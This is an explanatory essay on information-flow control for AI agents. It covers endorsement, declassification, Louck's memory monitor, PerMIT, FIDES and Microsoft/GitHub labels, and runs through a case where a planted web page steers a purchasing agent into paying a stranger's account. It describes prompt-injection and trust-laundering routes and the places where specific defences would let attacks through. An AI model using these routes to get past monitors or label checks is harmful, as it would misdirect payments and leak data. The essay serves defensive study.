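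Their rule that a model's output is always weak evidence is also too strict. A thermometer is sometimes wrong, but it counts as an observer because people have compared its readings with known temperatures. A company could likewise test a fraud-detection model on thousands of past payments known to be genuine or fraudulent. If the model was rarely wrong, its output for a new payment would be real evidence, even though it is a prediction rather than the result of a verified rule. As with Sightline, that evidence would be much weaker against an attacker who could test pages on the same model first.

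## Endorsement: when untrusted data may be given more trust

The company in the Harlow case has to get Harlow's account number from an outside source. Harlow might print it in a contract or read it out over the phone. Under Denning's and Biba's rules, anything that depends on an outside source keeps that source's low integrity, however many people check it. If the payment order accepts only trusted account numbers and no integrity label can be raised, the company can't pay a new supplier.

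Practical systems therefore allow endorsement, as when the finance clerk confirms the number with Harlow and enters it in the supplier register. But endorsement also gives an attacker a target, because if the rest of the system tracks labels correctly, the stranger's number can become trusted only through the rule for raising labels.

In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) prove that if a program in their small language passes their checker, an attacker who can change any untrusted data achieves no more than one who can act only where the program endorses or declassifies something. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those places.

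### Robust declassification

Declassification is the equivalent exception for secrets: a deliberate release of data to people who couldn't see it before. In *Robust Declassification* (2001), Zdancewic and Myers introduced the condition that attackers must not control such releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it by comparing two attackers. An active attacker, who can change untrusted data, should learn no more than a passive one, who only watches. Their example is close to this:

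```
if x: y = declassify(z)
```

Here `z` is secret and anyone can read `y`. An attacker who can change `x` decides whether the program releases `z`, and one who can get a different secret copied into `z` decides what the program releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can influence neither. Restricting who may declassify wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could get a program with that right to declassify the secret for them, as with any confused deputy.

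Robustness is sometimes too strict. Myers and colleagues describe a seller of information who lets customers choose which of two items to buy. The choice determines which secret the program releases, but the seller is happy to release either, so the program can endorse the choice. The company can likewise endorse the reference number on Harlow's invoice, because it will put whatever number Harlow chooses in the payment order. But it does care which account it pays, so it must check an account number before endorsing it.

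*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies robustness to such checks. The value being checked may affect whether it passes, but not the standard or how the system checks the value. Suppose an agent asks a second model whether a software package is the right one to install. That check isn't robust, because an attacker can choose a package name worded to persuade that model. In a robust check, the attacker can make a value fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted.

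This is why the clerk has to take Harlow's phone number from an old contract. The stranger's page also lists a phone number, and if the clerk called it, the stranger could answer and confirm the account.

An attacker might also influence whether a check happens. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for describing agents. In this language, a value stays untrusted if untrusted data led the program to endorse it. A web page therefore couldn't get its account number endorsed by claiming to be an official directory.

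### Transparent endorsement

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) links endorsement to secrecy by requiring endorsements to be *transparent*, meaning that whoever supplied the data could have read it. People usually know what they have sent, but a program can submit a value computed from a secret that the program's owner has never seen.

Their example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice bids £500. The label on her bid keeps Bob from reading it but lets his program compute with it, as long as the result stays equally secret. Bob's program submits Alice's bid plus £1. The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own bid, and Bob wins with £501 without having known Alice's bid.

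Transparent endorsement forbids this because Bob couldn't have read the value the program submitted. To satisfy the rule, the auctioneer labels each bid so that its own bidder can read it. Alice's bid then can't flow into Bob's, because Bob would be able to read the result. Under the original, stricter label, neither bidder could read a bid without the other's consent. Kanniwadi and Myers point out that this extra secrecy made the auction less secure.

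Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination of robust declassification and transparent endorsement *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it.

Transparent endorsement alone wouldn't stop the Harlow payment. The stranger wrote the account number and could read it, so endorsing it would be transparent. The rule limits how attackers can exploit an endorsement, but the company still has to decide what justifies one.

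### Malleable defences and three ways to launder

Louck's design for agent memory, which takes each item's origin from the channel it arrived on, adapts these ideas. Suppose a defence *D* gives each stored item *x* one of three labels, which rank from untrusted through agent to trusted. The defence is *malleable* if, for some item, the attacker can bring about a transformation *τ* such that:

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

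The transformation can have several steps, but none may involve real consent from the user or a trusted party. A defence is non-malleable if no such transformation raises any item's label. The clerk's phone call also raises a label, but it doesn't count as such a transformation because the clerk consents. Louck also uses "transparent endorsement" more loosely than Cecchetti and colleagues, to mean that only a trusted party, not the data itself, can raise a label.

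Louck identifies three transformations, or channels, that are open to somebody attacking an agent:

- *Self-summary*: the agent rewrites the stranger's page as its own note, which looks harmless and no longer has a link to the page.
- *Trusted-tool echo*: a tool that the company trusts returns the stranger's text, as the help desk did with the false ticket.
- *Manufactured corroboration*: the stranger puts the same account number on several websites, so that they appear to agree.

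Manufactured corroboration can make a model much more likely to judge a false claim true. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this with 80 false claims about invented people. The model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when it was given one news report of each. It accepted 71% when it was given three identical reports from different invented outlets, even though the extra copies added no new information. For another model, phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%.

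### Louck's construction

The construction is called TMA-NM, for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. Software outside the model, called the monitor, enforces it in four ways:

1. **Origin at writing.** When the agent stores an item, the monitor records its origin and sets what it may cause. Items from the user or a trusted tool may cause actions, the agent's own notes may only inform it, and outside content may cause no consequential action.
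2. **Inherited distrust.** Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. Girrens and Wang apply the same rule in *SPA*, where a summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity.
3. **Elevation.** An untrusted value can drive an action only if at least two independent trusted parties support that value, or the user authorises that specific action.
4. **A record of decisions.** The monitor logs each decision together with a hash of the log so far, so later changes to the log are detectable.

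The user's authorisation can be used only once. It covers a particular tool, value and amount, and includes a timestamp and a number that the system never reuses. If somebody changes the account after the user approves the payment, the authorisation no longer matches and the monitor blocks the payment.

The monitor can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so it checks the tool's inputs. It treats a result as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything the agent passed to it was trusted. The company has to leave off this list every tool whose contents an outsider can write. If the help desk were on the list, a search for "Harlow" would return the stranger's ticket with a trusted label, because the search term came from an employee.

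### The supplier payment under the construction

As under Denning's rules, the agent's note keeps the untrusted label of the stranger's page. When the agent drafts the April payment to the stranger's account, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It picks out the value that matters for security, which is the account number.
2. It checks whether an untrusted item led the agent to that number. The note did, so the monitor continues.
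3. It counts the independent trusted parties that support the number. The supplier register lists a different account, and the bank doesn't confirm that this one belongs to Harlow, so the count is zero.
4. It looks for a fresh authorisation. The employee asked the agent to pay the invoice but never approved this account, so there isn't one.
5. It blocks the payment and asks the employee to confirm the account.

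The stranger can't change this result by posting the number on ten more websites, because untrusted sources don't count in step 3. If the page had listed Harlow's real account, the register and the bank would both have supported it, and the payment would have gone through without a prompt.

The employee is now the remaining safeguard. They will notice the difference if they compare the number with an old contract, but if they approve every prompt, they will send the money to the stranger. In that case, the company would at least know who approved the account.

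### Three theorems in a small model

Louck described storing, retrieving and acting on memories in a formal model and had a program check every state that the model can reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two trusted parties for elevation. The theorems are about this model:

- *T1*: a defence is malleable if it decides from an item's content, or from a record of where the item came from that rewriting can erase. The program found a violation in three steps: store untrusted content, paraphrase it and act on it.
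- *T2*: without a record of origin made at writing, the model can reach a state in which untrusted content has caused a consequential action. Recording origin at that point is therefore necessary within the model.
- *T3*: fixed origins combined with the elevation rule are enough to prevent this. The security condition holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

To go beyond this small model, Louck also had the program start from every state that meets the security condition, reachable or not, and check that no single step breaks that condition. Louck argued by hand that this works for any number of memories and sessions.

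The model's rule for allowing an action is the same as its security condition, so it isn't very surprising that T3 holds for allowed actions. The check is useful because it shows that other steps, such as paraphrasing a note or starting a new session, don't create another way to violate the condition. It doesn't test whether real software assigns the right labels.

### The eight-model benchmark

Louck's benchmark, MEM-INV-Bench, covers 12 fields, including payroll and procurement, and its actions include making payments, changing settings and sending data. Louck compared TMA-NM with no defence and with three other kinds of defence, using eight models from six companies, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Lineage tracking* records which items the agent derived from which others. In a direct attack, the planted content reaches memory without passing through any of the three laundering channels.

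| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with two confirmations | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

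Without a defence, 74% of attacks succeeded through the agent's summaries, 68% through a tool's echo and 61% through manufactured corroboration. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks in each channel.

Lineage tracking resisted manufactured corroboration because the planted items kept their links to untrusted sources. It failed against summaries because it treated an item as trusted when no clear link remained. In a smaller test with three models, Louck tried a stricter version that refused such items. This cut the success rate of summary attacks from 78% to 0%, but 74% of echo attacks still worked, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

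Adjusting the content judge didn't solve the problem either, because a stranger's account number looks as harmless as the correct one. In another test with three models, the judge could stop every laundering attack only by also blocking every legitimate action. At a setting that allowed all the legitimate actions, it let through 25.9% of the attacks.

The capability result is much weaker evidence. Louck modelled this baseline on FIDES and CaMeL, two systems that track data while an agent works, but assumed that everything in memory was clean. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), who present another design for agent memory in *PerMIT*, point out that the baseline therefore treated retrieved memories as trusted. It had nothing to enforce, so its results match those of the undefended agent. The test shows what happens if a system drops its labels between sessions, as Ahad and colleagues found FIDES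 doing, but it doesn't show that capabilities fail when a system keeps its labels.

TMA-NM's 0% attack success rate follows largely from its design, as with the memory firewall PPMF, so its effect on legitimate tasks is more informative. In a related study with the same eight models, agents completed 96% of legitimate tasks with TMA-NM, the same as without a defence. When Louck removed elevation, every attack still failed because the origin remained fixed, but the agents completed only 77% of the tasks.

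The table's 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only actions that two trusted parties supported. If only one supports an action, the user has to confirm it. Louck hasn't measured how often real companies have two suitable sources. A small company might have only its supplier register, so its employees would have to confirm every payment based on outside information.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

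If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its data is still labeled as trusted. Requiring two confirmations doesn't help, because the monitor applies that rule only to values from items labeled untrusted.

Employees can cause the same error. Suppose an employee copies the stranger's account number from the web page and pastes it into a request to the agent. The number arrives on the user's channel, so Louck's monitor would treat it as the employee's own instruction. Jiang and colleagues treat pasted text as untrusted and typed text as trusted, which would catch the pasted number but not one the employee retypes from the page.

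The monitor must also identify which memory a value came from. In some of Louck's tests it did this by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Comparing text could also miss an account number that the model pieces together from fragments in several notes. Louck suggests attaching an unforgeable token to each value, but leaves the full design to future work.

### When two confirmations are independent

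Two parties can support the same account number because both checked it or because one copied it from the other. To distinguish these cases, *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows a rule from the study of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad that scholars assess by examining who passed them on. Two chains of transmission count as independent only if no narrator appears in both. Agreement between independent chains can raise a claim's grade up to a limit, but only if at least one chain is already reasonably good.

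The paper cites a model in which the chance of error falls roughly as *pⁿ* for *n* independent chains, each wrong with probability *p*. If two independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong about 0.25% of the time. If both copied the same directory, they will be wrong together 5% of the time, the same as one source alone.

Louck requires the two parties to have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. In a test with three models, an attacker who had taken over one trusted party never succeeded. An attacker who controlled two independent parties succeeded in 67% of attacks, but requiring a third confirmation stopped these attacks. When the two parties belonged to the same administrative domain, counting them separately let through 67% of attacks, while Louck's monitor counted them as one party and stopped all the attacks.

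This works only if the monitor has information about the connection. Suppose the company's register and its accounting software belong to different vendors, but a clerk fills in both from the same email. The two systems have separate identities and administrators, so the monitor may not detect that they share a source. Louck calls such hidden dependencies the remaining risk and suggests tracing where each party gets its data.

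The problem is worse if the parties are agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may give much less independent information than three independent agents would. Asking three copies of a model to approve the note about Harlow would be close to asking one model three times.

### Reusable and community endorsement in PerMIT

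PerMIT puts the decision to endorse at a *confirmation gate*. The main agent can't read untrusted memories and receives only references to them. When it tries to use a memory, the system shows the user, or a model acting as a verifier, the exact value, its source and the user's original request. Approval creates a trusted copy of the value for one named tool.

Jiang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or approved for that tool. The proof assumes that approval reflects what the user wants, so a careless user or a mistaken verifier can still let an untrusted value through.

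An approval in PerMIT is also broader than one in Louck's design, because the agent can reuse it and it isn't tied to the purpose, time or other details of a call. Once an employee has approved Harlow's account for the payment tool, the agent can pay Harlow's later invoices without asking again, but it could also pay another supplier's invoice into that account. Louck's single-use authorisation prevents that mistake but requires more prompts.

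Jiang and colleagues tested the gate on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted instructions stay inactive in memory until a later session. No attack succeeded with any of the three verifier models they tried. However, even with a gate that approved everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model, so the result is weak evidence that the verifiers judge well.

PerMIT can also pool approvals from many users. Each approval is a signed decision about exact content for a particular tool, and each identity counts once. The process works as follows:

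1. A shared item starts out untrusted, and every user who wants to use it has to approve it personally.
2. After *N* users have approved it for a tool, it becomes *community-confirmed*, and later users can use it with that tool without a prompt.
3. If a user rejects it before then, promotion stops and the next eligible users who need the item form a panel. In the main experiments, the panel has 31 members. Twenty acceptances clear the item, and 12 rejections remove it from the shared collection.

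A harmful item can therefore succeed by collecting enough approvals without a rejection, or by surviving the panel. Jiang and colleagues limit the risk of each attempt by adding the two chances:

risk ≤ (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*) + chance that the panel wrongly clears the item

Here *q* is the lowest chance that an honest reviewer catches the harmful item, and *f* is the number of identities that the attacker controls. For example, if the attacker needs approvals from eight honest reviewers and each misses the harmful item 40% of the time, the first part is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. Raising *N* makes this part smaller but doesn't affect the panel, so beyond a certain point only better reviewers reduce the risk.

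In the main simulated setting, the limit is 0.896% per attempt. The chance that a community ever accepts a harmful item rises with repeated attempts. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.896% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. In return for this risk, sharing saved each user in a simulated community of 120 an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%.

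The limit also depends on whether reviewers tend to make the same errors. When they did in the simulations, the risk rose, so Jiang and colleagues recommend using different models and users. In each run of their live test, however, models from a single family explored tasks, checked what they had learned and reviewed the shared items. None of the 12 planted items became community-confirmed, but that would happen about one time in nine even if each item had an independent one-in-six chance of being confirmed. The researchers didn't test an attacker who kept rewriting an item until the reviewers accepted it.

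Community endorsement could work well for Harlow's account if the approvals came from other customers who had each checked their own signed contract. If they had all looked at the stranger's directory page instead, their approvals would make the account number on that page community-confirmed, and the next company's agent could pay the stranger without asking anyone.

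## Planners that keep untrusted data out of an agent's decisions

PerMIT gives the main agent only references to untrusted memories, so the agent can't follow instructions it has never read. A *planner*, the part of an agent that decides which model query or tool call comes next, can apply the same method to everything the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents a planner named FIDES. It labels data, keeps untrusted data out of the main model's context where it can, and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

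### How a labelled agent blocks itself

The simplest planner gives the model the whole conversation at every step. If each item in the conversation has a label, the conversation carries the join of those labels, and so does any tool call the model proposes.

Suppose an employee types the details of an invoice and asks the purchasing agent to look up Harlow's opening hours online, then pay the invoice. The web page has the label U (untrusted), so the conversation gets that label too. The payment uses only the details the employee typed, which are labeled T (trusted). But the model proposed the payment after reading the page, so the payment also gets the label U and the software blocks it, along with every later payment in that conversation.

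This is Biba's low-water mark policy applied to a conversation, and it prevents the agent from completing many tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a basic planner using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 93.3% of Slack tasks without policies. With labels and policies on, it completed 37.5% and 20.0%, even though there were no attacks.

### Hidden variables and an isolated model

FIDES avoids much of this by storing untrusted data outside the conversation. It handles each tool result in four steps:

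1. It compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the conversation.
2. If adding a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a *variable*, together with its label.
3. It puts the variable's name into the conversation in place of the content.
4. If the model uses that name in a later tool call, FIDES fills in the content just before the call runs.

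For example, a mail server may have verified an email's sender, but anyone could have written the subject and body. The model sees the sender's address, with variable names in place of the subject and body. It can forward the email by passing those names along, without reading the text they stand for. The decision to forward keeps the label T (trusted), and the text keeps the label U (untrusted).

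Some tasks require a model to read the text. The main model can open a variable, but this adds the content to the conversation and changes the conversation's label. It can instead send a question about the variable to an isolated model, which has no tools and sees only the question and the variables it needs. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the joined label. An instruction planted in an email may still make the isolated model write something false, but it can't make that model call a tool.

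Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, trace this separation to the dual-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In the original version, the main model could see restricted answers from the isolated model, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. CaMeL, another 2025 design, also uses the pattern. Kolluri and colleagues say CaMeL's plan cannot depend on results that arrive while the agent works, whereas FIDES can open a variable and accept the more restrictive label. CaMeL enforces its rules through a custom Python interpreter, according to Ntousakis (2026) in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*.

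### Two policies for tool calls

The first policy in FIDES covers *consequential* calls, such as payments. Let *c* be the integrity label of the decision to make a call, and *a*₁ to *aₙ* the integrity labels of the values passed to the tool. The software allows the call only if:

*c* ⊕ *a*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *aₙ* = T

In words, the decision and every value in the call must depend only on trusted data.

The second policy covers calls that send data to somebody. Let *S* be the set of people allowed to read the data and *R* the set of people who would receive it. The software allows the call only if:

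*R* ⊆ *S*

Every recipient must already have the right to read the data. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has sent a question. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read anything it writes, which leaves only Alex ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}). The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex, even though nobody has tried to trick it.

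The second policy limits where an agent can send data, but it doesn't stop an attacker from directing the agent. A company can also allow calls that satisfy either policy. The agent may then send data to a new reader if the decision to send it came from trusted data, which is a form of robust declassification.

### Summarising three emails for a colleague

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise three emails from outside the company and send the summary to a colleague. For this task, the company requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allows untrusted text in the message. The table traces the labels through three planners.

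| Step | Basic planner | Variables only | Variables and an isolated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee makes the request | Conversation T | Conversation T | Conversation T |
| Agent fetches the emails | Conversation U | Conversation T, variable U | Conversation T, variable U |
| A model writes the summary | Conversation U, summary U | Main model opens the variable: conversation U, summary U | Isolated model writes it: conversation T, summary U |
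| Agent tries to send it | Decision U: blocked | Decision U: blocked | Decision T, recipient T, text U: allowed |

Only the third planner completes the task. If the company applied the first policy in full, it would block this planner too, because the summary is untrusted.

Allowing the untrusted text creates a risk. Costa and colleagues point out that one of the emails could tell the isolated model to write an empty summary. An email could also make it write that Harlow has a new bank account. FIDES would keep the label U on that statement until it was sent, but the colleague would see only a message from the employee. The attacker couldn't choose the recipient or start another tool call, but the statement would gain the employee's credibility.

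### Answers limited to yes or no

In the summary task, the agent makes the same tool calls whatever the emails contain. Other tasks depend on the content, as when an employee asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do this as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails into a variable.
2. The isolated model answers whether they contain a meeting request. The software restricts it to "yes" or "no" by ruling out every token that would break this format.
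3. The main model opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model creates the calendar entry, using the variable for the details.

Opening the answer adds untrusted data to the conversation, but very little of it. FIDES therefore gives each label a second part for the type of data, and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

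yes or no → choice from a fixed list → free text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight options carries at most three, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy can let an answer labeled (U, yes or no) affect a consequential action but block an answer labeled (U, free text) from doing so.

This is a limited form of endorsement. Nobody has checked the answer, but it has no room for a planted instruction. The attacker may still control which answer the isolated model gives, and even one bit can cause harm. If the agent asks whether Harlow's new account looks genuine, a false "yes" could release the payment. Asking which account in the supplier register an email refers to would be safer, because an attacker could make the isolated model choose the wrong account but couldn't add a new one to the register.

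The type also doesn't record how many answers the main model has opened, so the one-bit limit applies to each answer, not to the whole conversation. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so 27 answers could convey an eight-digit account number without changing the label. This is unlikely in ordinary tasks because an attacker would need the agent to ask the right 27 questions.

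Costa and colleagues' benchmark results don't test restricted answers, which they left out because most of the tasks didn't need them. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which compares FIDES with other defences, shows the main model only yes-or-no answers and choices from a list.

### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee behind FIDES is *explicit secrecy*, which concerns the copying of secrets to places that outsiders can see. Take one complete or partial run of an agent, and let *g* be the combined effect of its tool calls on stored data. Let *d*₁ be the data at the start, and *d*₂ any other starting data with the same public parts but possibly different secrets. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such *d*₂, the public parts of these two results are the same:

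*g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂)

The definition applies the same *g* to both, even if the agent would have made different calls starting from *d*₂. To check noninterference, one would run the agent again on *d*₂ and compare the two runs.

Suppose a confidential file records whether the company plans to buy Harlow. An agent that copies the plan into a public calendar violates explicit secrecy, because its *g* gives different public results for different plans. A second agent writes "busy" in the calendar if there is a plan and "free" if there isn't. It satisfies explicit secrecy because it writes a fixed word in any one run, but anyone who knows how it works can learn the secret from the calendar.

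FIDES could block the second agent in practice, because opening the file would make the conversation confidential. But it doesn't guarantee that an agent's decisions reveal nothing. An outsider who can see which tool calls an agent makes, and in what order, may still learn something. The model behind the definition also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy over the stronger property, noninterference, because noninterference would forbid almost every publicly visible call after an agent had read a secret. TaintDroid makes the same compromise. Applied to integrity, explicit secrecy would cover a stranger's account number that the agent copies into a payment, but not a web page that only persuades the agent to pay one genuine supplier before another.

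### The 2025 AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulations of an office, a travel service, a bank and Slack. They combined each task with every attack in its setting. Using GPT-4o with policies off, the basic planner carried out 152 attacks and FIDES carried out 21. With policies on, no attack succeeded against either planner.

The count of zero successful attacks for FIDES depends on a manual review, because the benchmark's software had counted three. The researchers rejected counts like these if the policy had blocked the attempted call. They also rejected them if the policy allowed the action, such as a calendar entry that disclosed nothing, or if the attack changed only the agent's text, for example by making it recommend a particular place to visit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports blocked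 calls being counted as successes, in a test that applies the FIDES policy with different software. Excluding altered text is reasonable in a test of harmful tool calls, but a false recommendation can still mislead the user.

The next table gives the average share of tasks completed across the four settings when there was no attack.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, without policies | 84% | 84% |
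| FIDES, without policies | 61% | 78% |
| Basic, with policies | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, with policies | 50% | 61% |

With policies on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's using GPT-4o and 16 points higher using o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. With policies off, FIDES's extra machinery lowered completion by 6.3 points with o1 and 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. Replacing an undefended o1 agent with FIDES and turning the policies on would lower completion from 84% to 61%.

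The effect varied by setting. In travel, the basic planner did better than FIDES under the same policies, because many travel tasks used tools that the policies allowed even after the agent had read untrusted data. In banking, 44% of the tasks depended on outside data. Many required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This makes the zero less informative about real systems, where nobody has a list of the attacks in advance. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The researchers had labelled transaction amounts trusted, and the agent changed the password because one amount was large. In a real account, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

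Second, the policy for payments checked only the decision to pay and ignored the labels on the account and amount. In the Harlow case, FIDES would have hidden the stranger's account number in a variable, provided the agent's note had kept its untrusted label. The model's decision to pay would have been trusted because it came from the employee's instruction, so FIDES would have filled in the stranger's account number and sent the money. The full version of the first policy would have blocked the payment because it also checks the values.

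The note might not have kept its label either. In the formal model, everything a tool writes gets a label, but the software for the benchmark assigned labels when tools read data. This may help explain why Ahad and colleagues found that FIDES usually lost its label between sessions.

### The 2026 reruns

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FIDES, reran it with newer models and the same policies. They also tested *Prudentia*, an extension that tells the model about the labels and policies. The last column of these GPT-5 results gives the total number of approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks.

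| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks without approvals using GPT-5, only slightly more than the 50.3% it completed using GPT-4o. Telling the model about the policies made a bigger difference than switching models.

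Before Prudentia opens a variable, it has to give its reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the content. For example, if an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But this gives the whole email the label T, so if a stranger has added an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, Prudentia can carry it out without another prompt. The experiment assumed that users make these decisions correctly.

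Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests exaggerated how much labels limit an agent. Those tests compared FIDES, working without approvals, with an undefended and unrestricted agent. In practice, many agents ask a person before each consequential call, so the fair comparison is at an equal number of approvals. By that measure, labels help even the basic planner. The argument is convincing for companies that require approval, but less so for users who have chosen "Always Allow", because they would notice only the tasks that FIDES can't finish.

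Prudentia also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than FIDES. Depending on the setting, FIDES with GPT-4o cost about 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the basic planner with labels, and Prudentia cost about 3.8 to 10.3 times as much. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs.

Another test, WASP, uses simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Planted text diverted an agent without labels in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. It never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting, so the agent never needed to read the hidden text to choose its next step.

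Other researchers have worked on gaps in this approach. In *APPA* (2026), software searches for a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks a call. *Flowsh* (2026) extends the labels to an agent's shell, a single tool through which the agent can run almost any command. Doing so increased running time by 17% to 34% in its tests. However, the comparison with NeuroTaint did not favour labels of this kind.

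### Labels in Microsoft and GitHub products

In 2026 Microsoft and GitHub began adding these labels to software that developers can use. In Microsoft's design, an MCP server puts labels in the metadata of each tool result, and the agent's program attaches labels to its next call. A server can also publish a policy for each tool, which the program uses to decide whether to allow a call, block it or ask the user. Older programs can ignore the extra metadata and still work.

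Microsoft applies this to the attack in which a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish private data. Once the agent has read both the untrusted issue and files from a private repository, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting anything publicly. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without approvals.

Three products support parts of the design:

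- **GitHub's MCP server** adds labels if a user turns the feature on. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the server's label code only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them. In May 2026, gokhanarkan (2026), in *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool*, called the label "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet". If the server can't find out whether a repository is private, it returns the file without a label.
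- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that keeps one label for the whole context. It checks selected tools from GitHub's server, but doesn't yet cover every tool or other MCP servers. As described, it works like the basic planner, so one untrusted result can restrict the rest of the conversation.
- **Agent Framework**, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, comes closest to FIDES. Microsoft (2026) announced the feature on 20 May. It hides untrusted results by default and can send questions about them to an isolated model.

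Microsoft's documentation describes the Agent Framework feature as experimental and available only in Python. Once untrusted text enters the main context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the text. Approval prompts show the tool and the label that caused the problem, but users can't see where each part of the label came from. The isolated model can answer only one question at a time and can't hold a longer exchange.

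Missing labels can also expose secrets. By default, the framework treats an unlabeled tool's results as untrusted, which is the cautious choice for integrity, but also as public, which lets them pass checks for private data. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the agent could read a salary and include it in a public comment, provided the comment tool checks only for private data, as the one in Microsoft's example does. Developers can change this default, but they have to notice the problem first.

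Developers also have to write the labels. To connect an ordinary MCP server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, they specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels the results, and supply a policy. Ntousakis proposes a simpler gateway, SAMOS, which gives each tool one label for what it reads and another for where it writes. In the GitHub attack, SAMOS would block the agent from opening a private repository after it had read the public issue. Developers still have to label every tool by hand, and a single read label doesn't fit a tool that can read both public and private repositories. SAMOS also tracks only confidentiality, so it wouldn't detect a stranger's account number in a payment.

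### Private repositories as trusted sources

GitHub's server labels files from public repositories untrusted and files from private repositories trusted. According to gokhanarkan, this is because anyone can propose changes to a public repository, but only collaborators can get changes into a private one. Lockdown mode rests on a similar assumption, since it doesn't affect private repositories. GitHub's automated agent workflows have a filter that sets the minimum trust level for content an agent may read. By default, the minimum is "approved" in public repositories, and there is no minimum in private ones.

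Microsoft describes both files and issues from private repositories as trusted. But the label code documented on pkg.go.dev, in a version from 18 May 2026, always treats issues as untrusted because an attacker could have influenced their content. The stricter rule is better because many companies automatically copy customers' messages into private issues, and anyone can write one of those messages.

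There are good reasons to trust the files. A company's developers wrote most of them, and an agent that treated its own company's code as untrusted would constantly have to ask for approval. Labeling files by who can write to the repository is also much safer than judging their text.

But collaborators often add text they didn't write. A developer might copy an open-source package and its documentation into the repository, or save a customer's email as a test file. An agent might save a note there about Harlow, based on the stranger's web page. The collaborator or agent has permission to change the files, so the server labels the outside text trusted the next time an agent reads it. This is trust laundering, with the repository as one of the intermediaries, because nobody has decided that the text is reliable.

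In Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel, a call from a context labeled trusted is allowed to send data to people who couldn't read it before. This rule is based on the assumption that no attacker influenced the decision. If an instruction in a copied package leads the agent to post confidential text, the call still counts as trusted, so the policy allows it. If the same instruction had come from a public issue, the context would have been untrusted, and the agent would have had to ask before showing the text to new readers.

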